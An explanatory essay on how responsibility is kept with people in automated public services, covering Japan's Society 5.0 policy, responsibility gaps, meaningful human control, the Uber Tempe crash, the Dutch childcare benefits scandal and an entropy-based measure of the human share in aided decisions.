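# Keeping humans responsible for decisions in highly automated public services

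## The claim that people choose the goals and machines carry them out

Human-centred social system design means arranging technology, institutions and rules together so that people set the aims of a service and answer for its results. It applies to services the public depends on, such as transport, electricity, deliveries and medical care, whether the state or a company runs them. Computers already do part of the work in all of these services, and as they take on more, policymakers need to explain what is left for people to do. A common answer is that people choose the goals, machines carry them out, and people stay responsible for what happens.

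Japan has built a national programme on the idea that people choose the goals and machines carry them out. The government launched Society 5.0 in its 2016 science and technology plan, as a vision of a society that runs on linked data and automated control but keeps people at its centre. The number marks it as the step after today's information society. Researchers from the engineering company Hitachi and the University of Tokyo have since explained the reasoning at length, with worked examples that show fairly clearly what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

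### How the loop works

The researchers use an air conditioner as their first example. It measures a room's temperature, compares the reading with the setting, switches the airflow on or off, and measures again. Power supply and railways run on the same principle, with more sensors and better models. Society 5.0 would connect controls that now run separately, for energy, transport, medical care or shopping, so that they share data and work together. The results would shape what people do as well as what equipment does. Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2024), describes the same cycle in a slide from the Cabinet Office: sensors send large amounts of data to computers, AI analyses it, and the results return to the physical world automatically as information and proposals.

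Data become information, and information becomes knowledge, between the sensors and the action. The researchers illustrate the differences with a town whose population is falling. Data are records, such as each resident's age, sex, household and address in the municipal register. They become information when an official sorts them by age and compares ten years of them, because the sorting serves a purpose and shows that the town is shrinking. Knowledge allows somebody to act on that finding. It comes from comparing the town with other towns and with known patterns, and it might show that young people are moving away or that residents are having few children. Each case would need a different policy. The policy the town adopts affects the population, the register records the change, and the cycle starts again.

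A computer that runs this cycle needs a model of the thing it controls. For a simple air conditioner, the model is a single number, the room's temperature. For a city, it would have to cover roads, railways, shops, weather and much else. When the outcome differs from the forecast, the software adjusts the model until the two agree, and this constant correction makes such systems useful. However, the machine measures its errors only against the setting it was given. It responds if the room settles at 27 degrees when someone asked for 24, but if 24 was a poor choice and the people in the room are shivering, someone outside the system has to notice.

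Knowledge then affects the world either indirectly, through a person's decision, or directly, with no person in between. City transport planning is an example of indirect use. Planners used to work from hand counts of traffic, taken at a few sites and several years apart. With data from smartphones, travel cards and street cameras, a planner could watch the whole city move in real time and show residents and businesses a visual model of it before anyone decides on a change. The researchers' example of direct use is the traffic signal.

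Today's traffic signals follow a program that people wrote. Drivers want little congestion, people who live beside the road want little exhaust, pedestrians want short waits, and level crossings tie the signals to the railway timetable. The researchers think it is nearly impossible for people to write a program that meets all these demands as well as possible. Instead, people would define the best traffic state. The system would take in traffic volumes, exhaust levels and waiting times, learn what tends to follow from each pattern of lights, allow for weather and public events, and then control the signals by rules derived from the data. People would decide how to balance drivers' wish to keep moving against pedestrians' wish to cross, consulting as many of those affected as possible, above all residents. Automation would then carry out what they agreed. The researchers expect decisions by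 people and decisions by machines to exist side by side, and do not see this arrangement as a step toward full automation.

Even for traffic lights, the agreement at the public meeting has to become a formula, and the weights in that formula determine whose time matters more. Traffic lights help make the claim attractive, partly because seconds of waiting and grams of exhaust are easy to count. The researchers recognize that the problem quickly gets hard. They ask whether people sharing one air-conditioned room should average their preferred temperatures, debate the setting, vote, or let one person choose. They consider this an easy case and add that well-being mostly cannot be quantified the way temperature can.

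Linking services together adds a difficulty, though those who make this claim treat it mainly as a benefit. Congestion in a city may come from floods that block the roads after rain, from fear of crime on public transport, or from a polluted river that puts people off the river bus. A linked system could find such causes, and better drains might cost less than a new subway. But a goal that one group set for traffic then leads to action by a water authority, which has its own goals and answers to somebody else.

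### Where the account strains

Until now, people and computers have turned data into knowledge together. In Society 5.0, the researchers write, this will happen without human intervention, and people will have better access to the resulting knowledge. They also want people to decide what that knowledge is for. These positions are in tension, though they do not contradict each other. A council that picks one of three signal plans, each with a forecast, depends on the system for both the forecasts and the set of options. If a fourth plan would have suited the town better, the councillors have no obvious way to find out.

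The researchers worry about a milder form of this, in which people might lose their agency and passively follow recommendations about what to buy or which services to use. They propose educating citizens to read data critically and use it themselves. Residents of Barcelona did this when they put pollution sensors on their balconies and cited the readings in campaigns for better environmental policy.

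Education does less to resolve another difficulty, which comes from the researchers' own advice on steering behaviour. They prefer gentle inducements to rewards and punishments, partly because people who save energy without any visible reward tend to conclude that they care about saving energy. A subtle inducement can therefore foster the values that planners hope for. If it does, the system that carries out people's goals also helps to form them, which weakens the claim that people choose the goals. The researchers recognise that some people may feel dread at this. They ask who has the right to induce behaviour in others but leave the question open.

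They also concede that nothing guarantees a highly computerised society will be centred on people, and they fear that advances in AI could make it more inhumane. MEXT sets a similar condition on its slide, where a human-centred society follows only once the automatic feedback creates value for the economy or helps to solve social problems. On either account, the feedback loop could work perfectly without producing a human-centred society.

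### What Japanese policy promises now

Officials at Japan's Cabinet Office drew up a matrix of the ethical, legal and economic issues that AI raises in different parts of life. They ask who is responsible for accidents during automated driving, and whether traffic law needs revision for people who control vehicles remotely. In medicine, they ask who is responsible for erroneous diagnoses, and whether a diagnosis by AI counts as medical practice. The officials write that existing laws do not clearly determine who is responsible for the output of an AI system, or of a person and an AI system working together. They suggest clarifying responsibility according to the level of automation and covering the remaining risks with insurance. They also wonder whether insurers can keep basing premiums on a driver's attributes and experience once accidents depend more on software than on drivers.

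A powered exoskeleton, a suit that adds strength to the wearer's limbs, can take its commands from electrical signals in the muscles. A less familiar question is whether the wearer should bear responsibility if the suit malfunctions and causes an accident, on the ground that the signal reflected the wearer's will. Here a person supplies the goal and a machine carries it out almost directly, but it still seems odd to hold the wearer responsible. Someone who wanted to lift a box did not want what the faulty motor did, and their intention gave them no power over it.

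Official enthusiasm for Society 5.0 has cooled a little. Japan's sixth science and technology plan stressed it as a social vision, while the seventh, which covers the five years from April 2026, gives more weight to basic research, economic growth and economic security, according to the OECD's summary in *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026). The Japanese text, the Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), supports this summary. It keeps Society 5.0 "in mind" and defines the desired society as prosperous, safe and secure, with room for each person to pursue well-being in their own way. The definition does not include the phrase "human-centred". When the plan was approved on 27 March 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi presented it as a strategy for making science, technology and innovation a driver of growth, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan in *Council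 for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026). The older idea survives in one passage of the plan, which describes the introduction of new technology as a process of reaching social consensus that citizens, industry, universities and government carry out together.

Japan's AI law, fully in force since 1 September 2025 according to the OECD, contains even less about people choosing the goals. The government's Japanese Law Translation service publishes it in English under the title *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Article 1 gives the law's purpose as better lives for citizens and sound economic development. Article 3 adds research capacity, industrial competitiveness and, because misuse could harm citizens' rights, transparency. The Act does not use the term "human-centred". Under Article 8, citizens are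 to try to deepen their understanding of AI and cooperate with government measures, but these duties do not include choosing the goals. When AI infringes people's rights, the government is to analyse the cases and issue guidance or advice, but the Act has no rule on who must compensate whom.

The human-centred aim is most explicit in the plan that the government must draw up under this law. In July 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office, in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), committed the country to a human-centred AI society that respects individual dignity, and to institutions under which people solve problems with AI "while retaining responsibility for decision-making". The Cabinet Office describes AI as changing from a tool that helps to draft documents into something that can make and execute decisions for whole organisations. It warns that agentic AI, meaning systems that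 plan, act, check the results and revise their plans by themselves, may blur who is responsible. It made the commitment before deciding in general which people would be responsible and for what, since it lists as tasks still to do both the allocation of responsibility when AI causes damage and the question of which judgements people should be responsible for.

### What "responsible" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "responsibility" has at least four meanings, which an accident at a public swimming pool can illustrate. A boy shoves his friend into the shallow end, and the friend breaks a wrist. The boy has causal responsibility, which depends on how much a person's own choices contributed to an outcome. The lifeguard on duty has role responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a post or task, whatever the holder can in fact influence. Keeping order at the poolside was the lifeguard's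 job even if the shove took half a second and happened behind a pillar. If a court orders the company that runs the pool to pay for the treatment, the company bears liability, a legal duty to compensate or undergo punishment for harm. The pool's manager has accountability, which means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The manager must explain to the town council why only one lifeguard was working that afternoon, and the council can end the contract if it dislikes the explanation.

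In this case the four kinds of responsibility fall on four different parties, and nobody finds that strange. In many ordinary jobs they fall mostly on one person. A bus driver who runs a red light made the choice, had a duty to stop, may be fined and will have to explain it to the employer.

Automation tends to spread different kinds of responsibility across different people. Imagine that the traffic system shortens the pedestrian phase at one crossing, and a car hits an elderly man who is still on the road. The residents who voted to favour traffic flow and the engineers who turned the vote into a formula all contributed to the outcome, though it is hard to say how much. An operator in the control room had a duty to watch that junction, whether or not the screen showed anything wrong. The city may owe compensation, and the head of its transport department may have to face the council. People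 remained responsible throughout, in the sense that some contributed to the accident, some had a duty to watch for it and some had to answer for it, but no one person had much influence over it.

A government can therefore easily honour a promise to keep people responsible on paper, by writing a duty into a job description or naming a payer in a statute, without giving anyone more control over the lights. Whether this is fair to the person who bears the duty is a separate question, and in some cases there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. It is unclear which sense of responsibility the phrase in the Cabinet Office's AI plan refers to. The plan puts human agency at the core and explains it as the capacity to account for decisions, which suggests accountability. It postpones work on who bears responsibility when damage occurs, which sounds more like liability. Causal responsibility,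 the sense in which a person's choices made a difference, gets the least attention, though the claim that people choose the goals seems to depend on it most.

### Where the person stands

How much a person can influence an automated process depends a good deal on their role in it. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. At the traffic junction, this person would have to confirm every change of the lights, which would be too slow to manage traffic. A human on the loop monitors the process and can intervene. This person would sit in a control room with a map of the city and a switch that returns any junction to a fixed timetable. A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews the overall results. This might be a councillor who votes on the balance between drivers and pedestrians and reads a quarterly report on waiting times.

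The Hitachi and Tokyo researchers propose an arrangement for traffic signals that puts people over the loop. This is easy to miss because people tend to associate keeping humans in control with a control room or someone clicking to confirm.

Official usage is not yet stable. Japan's Cabinet Office notes that the concepts are still under discussion and defines them a little differently. It uses "in the loop" for direct involvement in carrying out a task, and "on the loop" for responsibility for both the overall design of a process and monitoring it. It replaces "over the loop" with "in the lead", which means that people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative in decisions. "In the lead" expresses an aspiration more than a position. It doesn't specify what the person sees, how often they act, or what they can stop, and those details determine whether people really keep the initiative.

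Each position also relies on the person to disagree with the machine when disagreement is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. A doctor who follows a program that is usually better than the doctor is not biased for that reason alone, and ignoring a good system is also a mistake. An operator in the control room shows the bias if they see on camera that pedestrians are stranded in the middle of the road but leave the junction alone because the status display reads "normal". People over the loop have more time to think, but they can make the same mistake. For example, a councillor may get letters saying that a crossing gives elderly people too little time, and set them aside because the quarterly report shows a good average waiting time.

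## Why automation can leave nobody fairly responsible

On the traditional view, people deserve blame for a harm only if they had knowledge and control, meaning that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have acted differently. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle lacked knowledge, and one who gives the right drug an hour late because the lift broke down lacked control. Someone else may be at fault in both cases, perhaps the pharmacist or the firm that services the lift. A responsibility gap opens when harm has occurred and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

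Ordinary machines seldom cause this trouble, because manufacturers and operators divide the responsibility between them. As Andreas Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004), operators learn from the manual how a machine will behave, and being able to predict it lets them control it. In his example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns down the house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A few accidents have always fallen outside this scheme. Nobody would blame a technician who lost a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. Society accepts such losses and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

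Software that learns from data weakens both conditions. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights, which engineers cannot read like a list of rules. They can only run test cases, so their knowledge of how it behaves is incomplete. Control weakens further if the software keeps learning in use, because its behaviour then depends on what happens after its release. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

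### The argument for a gap

Matthias starts from a moral premise, that it is unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. He adds five claims about machines that learn:

1. Programmers lose control of their product as methods advance. They can check every line of a conventional program, but not the meaning of a network's weights, and with some methods the machine writes its own code.
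2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, so the original program no longer settles what it will do.
3. A machine that has to adapt to changing conditions must keep learning while it works, and so it will make mistakes while it works.
4. In a growing number of cases no person can supervise the machine, because it has information the supervisor lacks, because it works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
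5. Society cannot do without such machines, since simpler programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis.

If this is right, society must either give up learning machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias thinks giving them up is unrealistic, so the responsibility gap would remain.

The claim that machines must learn while in use seems too strong as a general rule. Developers train many systems first and then keep the weights unchanged until the next update, so they can test each version. The claim about supervision treats two different situations as one. Nobody can direct sixteen lifts moment by moment, but when a hospital decides that a second reader would cost too much, a manager can answer for that choice. Matthias's own medical example falls somewhere between the two. The program looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist,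 and its makers tuned it to miss very few cancers, which produces more false alarms. A specialist could check every alarm, but a hospital that had a specialist would not need the program.

People often deserve blame for taking a risk even when they could not foresee its exact outcome. A driver who speeds past a school can be blamed for hitting a child without having known which child would step into the road. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies the same reasoning to a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. The manager could not foresee the crash, but could and should have known better than to release the car. Matthias argues that knowing how often a machine fails is not enough to make someone responsible, because a statistic does not rule out any particular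 error. He is right about statistics, but even he allows that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning. If people can be blamed for taking such risks, a gap in blame remains only where the decision to use the machine was reasonable, everyone took proper care, and harm followed anyway. Such cases exist, but there are probably fewer of them than Matthias's argument suggests.

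### Four gaps in one hospital

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, and that machine learning is only one of their causes. A large bureaucracy can produce them without any AI.

A hospital licenses a program that sorts brain scans so that radiologists read the most urgent first. The program has learned from past records that scans from one small outpatient machine rarely show anything serious. The hospital then closes its main scanner for repairs and sends emergency patients to the small one. A woman with a bleed in her brain waits five hours before anyone reads her scan, and she never fully recovers her speech.

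The culpability gap concerns blame for wrongdoing. The supplier tested the program on the hospital's own records, and it met the agreed standard. The radiologists read the scans in the order they received them, as instructed. The manager who redirected the patients had no reason to suspect that the choice of scanner could affect the program's results. Each of them contributed to what happened, and each has a decent excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It is older than computers, but opaque software gives more people a valid excuse. This gap would close if a court found that the supplier should have tested for a change of scanner.

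Moral accountability is the ordinary expectation that people can explain their actions to one another, whether or not anyone is accusing them. The woman's husband asks the radiologist why the scan waited. He wants to understand what happened, and may not want to punish her. The radiologist can tell him that the scan was low in the queue, but not why, and the supplier's engineers may not know either.

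The public accountability gap opens when the regional health committee calls in the hospital's director, who owes it an explanation but cannot fully give one. Ward staff used to decide which patient came first, and the committee could have asked them about it. Data analysts at a private company now make part of that decision, and the company treats its methods as a trade secret. Even if the company's files contain a good explanation, the committee would not get it. This gap comes from a contract, so simpler software would not close it.

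Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote the aims of the service. It fails when people do not know they have it, or lack the means or the will to carry it out. The hospital had this gap weeks before the woman arrived. The engineers cared about reading speed, the radiologists saw the queue as the IT department's concern, and nobody had the job of asking whether a change of scanner mattered. A hospital can do more about this gap than any other, because it can act before anyone gets hurt.

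A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Software that displays its reasons would help the radiologist talk to the husband, but an explanation after the event would not have let anyone foresee the delay. Strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, would get the family compensation but leave the director with nothing to tell the committee. Adding a human supervisor may help least. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of drone swarms for disaster response, lists what effective oversight requires: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A radiologist who clicks "accept" on a queue of two hundred scans has very little of that power or information.

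### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that meaningful human control could narrow all four gaps. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical theory in 2018. Engineers usually say that a person controls a machine when the machine reliably reacts to what the person does. This theory asks whether the people, software and organisation, taken together, fit human reasons and human abilities. It sets two conditions:

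- **Tracking:** the system as a whole responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design or use understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that others may rightly hold them to account for it, and is able to live up to that role.

A system can meet either condition and fail the other. Suppose the hospital's chief radiologist helped configure the program, knows its limits thoroughly, and has agreed in writing to answer for it. She has set it to put quick, simple scans first because the hospital has a target for scans read per day. Tracing succeeds because a well-informed person can be held responsible, but tracking fails because the order of the queue doesn't depend on urgency, the reason that matters most to patients and doctors. Now suppose the program ranks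 scans well by urgency, but the one employee who understood it has retired and the supplier has gone out of business. Tracking succeeds for now, but tracing fails because nobody is left who could notice if the program stopped ranking scans correctly.

Tracking does not require anyone to program moral values into a computer, since staff can supply the judgement if the arrangement lets them. A vehicle with no supervisor can also meet the tracking condition, for example on a dedicated lane with signs it can read and little unexpected traffic.

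The theory is less helpful for deciding whose reasons count. Patients, doctors, the finance department and the health ministry all have reasons, and a queue that tracks one group's reasons may neglect another's. The theory also doesn't define how much understanding is enough for tracing, though other researchers have tried to quantify the human contribution. The theory works well as a list of questions to ask before a service opens, but it is harder to use as a pass-or-fail test.

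### The person who absorbs the blame

When it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, whoever was nearest may be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

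One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed too much water was flowing. They had no direct reading of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also put up with a troublesome filter for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless reported human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the control room's designers.

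Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and that months of inquiry came before the publicity. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and they appear to outsiders to have had a chance to stop it.

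Both things were true in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault.

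An employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her phone, which she had put near the bottom of the centre console, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

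Decisions Uber made well before that evening contributed to the crash. Uber's driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it did not make an emergency stop, because Uber had designed it to leave that to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had no adequate way to deal with operators' inattention, which the investigators call a typical effect of supervising automation. The other factors they listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

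Elish records that within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver could face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's concept fits this case only in part. The operator had a steering wheel, a working brake and probably enough time, so she was not blameless as a Therac-25 technician was. The concept fits the distribution of blame much better, since one person received all the criminal punishment for a failure that several parties had helped to cause. But the case is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the people who switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking knew what they were doing and could have left both on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci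 argue that the legal process relied on a narrow idea of control, which picked out the person able to brake and overlooked Uber's decision to test an unsafe system in public and Arizona's wish to attract technology companies. On that reading, several parties deserved some blame. Officials who hear that automation has made responsibility impossible to assign might first check whether they have considered anyone besides the operator.

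### Doubts about the gap

Several philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about robots in war, compare the robots to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. They would treat AI the same way, provided that it reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But they object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges and not yet for AI, and that experts would decide what "as rarely as the technology allows" means, when that question belongs to the public. The comparison can still help service designers see which standards are missing. The hospital could agree on an acceptable rate of dangerous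 delays before it buys the program, and ask patients as well as engineers what the rate should be.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who worry about such gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and public anger may settle on a scapegoat. But insurance can compensate victims, and inspections can encourage care, without any finding of blame. Königs's challenge therefore helps designers work out what a particular service would lose if nobody were to blame, and which of those things it could provide in another way.

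Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility takes several forms, so people can still demand answers and changes when nobody deserves punishment, and that our practices are flexible enough to cover new technology. This is a fair criticism of anyone who equates responsibility with blame. It helps less in the case of the radiologist, who is willing to answer the husband's question but doesn't have the information.

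John Danaher sees some value in responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, and handing the decision to a machine could sometimes spare them. The argument is persuasive when the choice really is tragic and the public has approved the rule the machine follows beforehand. It doesn't excuse the hospital in the scan case, where the delay came from an oversight and a better arrangement would have wronged nobody.

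Another group of philosophers argues that people can take responsibility for things they did not control. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to bear the blame for what an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that people can choose to make themselves answerable for harm done by AI. Parents do something similar when they apologise for a window their child broke. This reply is the easiest to build into a service, because a hospital can name a director who will answer for the queue. It is also easy to abuse, because a junior employee might sign such an undertaking to keep a job and then take the blame for a system they do not control. The undertaking means something only if the person making it has the authority to change or stop the system.

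A more radical proposal is to hold the machine responsible for harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper suggests giving such agents a limited legal personhood, much as maritime law lets a court seize a ship whose owners are out of reach. That may be sensible for software with no owner. But hospitals and power companies are easy to find, and giving their software legal personhood would mainly help them shift the blame to it.

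### Turning the conditions into design tasks

If people can fairly take responsibility only under certain conditions, designers can try to create those conditions in advance. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022), a paper from Delft University of Technology on government algorithms, sets three conditions: moral agency, which is the ability to understand the moral significance of one's actions and act on it; freedom and control; and knowledge. The paper then divides a person's duties into five kinds and applies them to the Dutch tax authority, which used a learning program from 2013 to 2019 to select childcare benefit applications for fraud checks.

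| Kind of responsibility | General duty | In the childcare benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make sure the intended result comes about | Check applications and pay benefits correctly |
| Negative task | Do no harm along the way | Keep innocent families out of fraud investigations |
| Self-monitoring | Keep checking that the process works, and change it if it does not | Understand how the program changes as it learns |
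| Supervisory | Make sure that others act properly | See that staff use the risk score only as a prompt for their own assessment |
| Meta-task | Make it possible for people to meet their other duties | Give staff the reasons behind a score and the freedom to disagree |

The Dutch authority failed badly at the meta-task, which is the most original item. The program gave each application a risk score and sent those above 0.8 to a civil servant, along with some of the highest scores below that line. A human therefore assessed every suspicious case, but saw only the score, with no explanation, and could not choose whether to investigate. The program counted lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and it kept adjusting its weights according to which cases staff had judged correct or incorrect. Some employees raised concerns about the harm to families, but their managers received legal advice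 that the authority was merely carrying out the law, and the concerns led to no changes.

The authority's rules caused harm as well as the program. Under its all-or-nothing policy, a missing signature could oblige a family to repay benefits for up to five years. A separate rule automatically labelled anyone who owed more than 3,000 euros as acting with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. The government later found that 94% of those labels were wrong. A better screen for the civil servants would not have changed that rule, so Sattlegger and colleagues extend the meta-task to ministries and parliament, which set the conditions in which everyone below them works. The researchers also concede that they could not satisfactorily divide responsibility among individuals afterwards, partly because they had only reports by government bodies and non-governmental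 organisations, and partly because nobody had designed the system with individual responsibility in mind.

Software engineers have begun to write such duties into specifications. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue that at least one person must keep decisive control and an informed understanding of the results. Their method compares what the software does with what each human role can see and change, and turns every mismatch into a written requirement. Experts rated the resulting documents higher than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. Most of the participants who wrote the documents were students, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on a real industrial project.

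For the brain scans, such a requirement might make the supplier show radiologists why a scan ranks low and let them move it up. Another might make the facilities manager tell a named doctor about any change of scanner, and give that doctor the authority to switch the program off until someone has retested it.

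## Measuring how much the human contributes

A radiologist may have the authority to move a scan up the queue but never use it, or use it every day without changing anything that matters. To find out whether staff make a difference, a hospital needs to measure their influence. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to do this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They treat a person's causal responsibility as the share of the decisions that the machine's output cannot account for, averaged over many cases.

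### Entropy and the human share

The measure relies on entropy, a number for how uncertain something is. Entropy is calculated from the surprise of each possible outcome, which is log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p. An outcome with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, one with a probability of a quarter has 2 bits, and one with a probability of an eighth has 3. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A decision that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0, and one that goes the same way nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is rarely surprising.

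For a yes-or-no decision, let X be the person's action and Y the machine's classification. The formula is then:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The denominator is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do before the observer sees the machine's classification. The numerator is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer sees it. The numerator equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the joint entropy of the person's action X and the classification Y minus the entropy of the classification.

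Suppose hospital software flags 10% of prescriptions as possibly dangerous, and a pharmacist decides which ones to hold back. Anna holds back 98% of the flagged prescriptions and 1% of the others. If an observer knows whether a prescription was flagged, the uncertainty about her decision is 0.14 bits for a flagged prescription and 0.08 bits for an unflagged one, or about 0.09 bits on average across all prescriptions. Without the flags, the observer would know only that she holds back 10.7% of all prescriptions, which leaves 0.49 bits. Her share is the ratio of 0.09 to 0.49, or about 0.18. Ben holds back 60% of the flagged prescriptions and 5% of the others.

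| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Held back, of 100 flagged | 98 | 60 |
| Held back, of 900 unflagged | 9 | 45 |
| Held back in total | 107 | 105 |
| Uncertainty before seeing the flag (bits) | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Uncertainty after seeing the flag (bits) | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Human share | 0.18 | 0.73 |

An auditor who counted only the total would find almost no difference between them.

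Ben's higher score does not mean he is the better pharmacist, because the score does not measure the quality of judgement. A pharmacist who ignored both the software and the prescription and tossed a coin would score exactly 1, since an observer could not use the flag to predict the result. Douer and Meyer avoid this difficulty in their calculations by assuming a rational person who makes the best use of all available information. Anything in the decision that the machine does not explain then comes from something the person knew, but real pharmacists also get tired and guess.

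Low scores are ambiguous too, because a person can get one by approving whatever the software recommends or by independently reaching the same decisions. If the software and a pharmacist were both always right, the pharmacist would score 0 even if she had checked every prescription without looking at the software's flag. A low score is still a useful warning, and a hospital could investigate it by hiding the flags on a random sample of prescriptions and seeing whether the pharmacist's decisions change.

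### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer first applied the model to weapons that identify targets and let an operator decide whether to fire. They describe the machine and the operator by their sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell a target from something that resembles one. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and both weigh the possible errors in the same way, the operator's share falls below 20%. At more than three times, it is close to zero, even though the operator still makes the final decision on every shot.

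The human's share rises again when the person and the machine weigh errors differently. A pharmacist who fears poisoning a patient more than delaying a prescription should be wary of software whose makers had the opposite priority, even if the software is much better at recognising danger.

In this model, a human in the loop and a human on the loop have the same share, because pressing an approval button and leaving a stop button alone both let the action go ahead. However, the model ignores time. An operator who has stopped paying attention blocks an action that needs approval but lets through one that proceeds unless stopped, so the distinction matters a good deal wherever people get distracted.

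### Two experiments

The model describes what an ideally rational person would do. To see what people actually do, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two laboratory experiments. (Anyone who looks up the formula there should know that its expanded form contains a misprint, and subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y).)

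In the first experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors. They saw rectangles on a screen, each standing for a product, and had to decide whether each product was intact or defective. Intact products were mostly short and defective ones mostly long, but the two groups overlapped, so nobody could be certain. A red or green light showed a machine's classification. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact product and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half of them had a hard version of the task, in which an ideal judge working alone would be right 69% of the time, and half had an easier version, in which that judge would be right 87% of the time. Everyone judged 100 rectangles with a weak machine (69% accurate) and 100 with a strong one (87% accurate).

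| Student's task | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when students had the hard task and the strong machine. These students should have followed the light almost every time, but they kept relying on their own eyes. This larger human share made the decisions worse, and the students and machine together performed worse than the machine alone. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability.

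In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two strong machines. The first was set to weigh errors the same way as the students' scoring. The second was set to miss so few defects that it showed a red light for 65% of the intact products, and only about half of its red lights were correct. The model predicted a human share of 12% with the first machine and 73% with the second, but the measured shares were 43% and 85%. The students were right to rely less on the overcautious machine, but as before, they relied too little on the other one.

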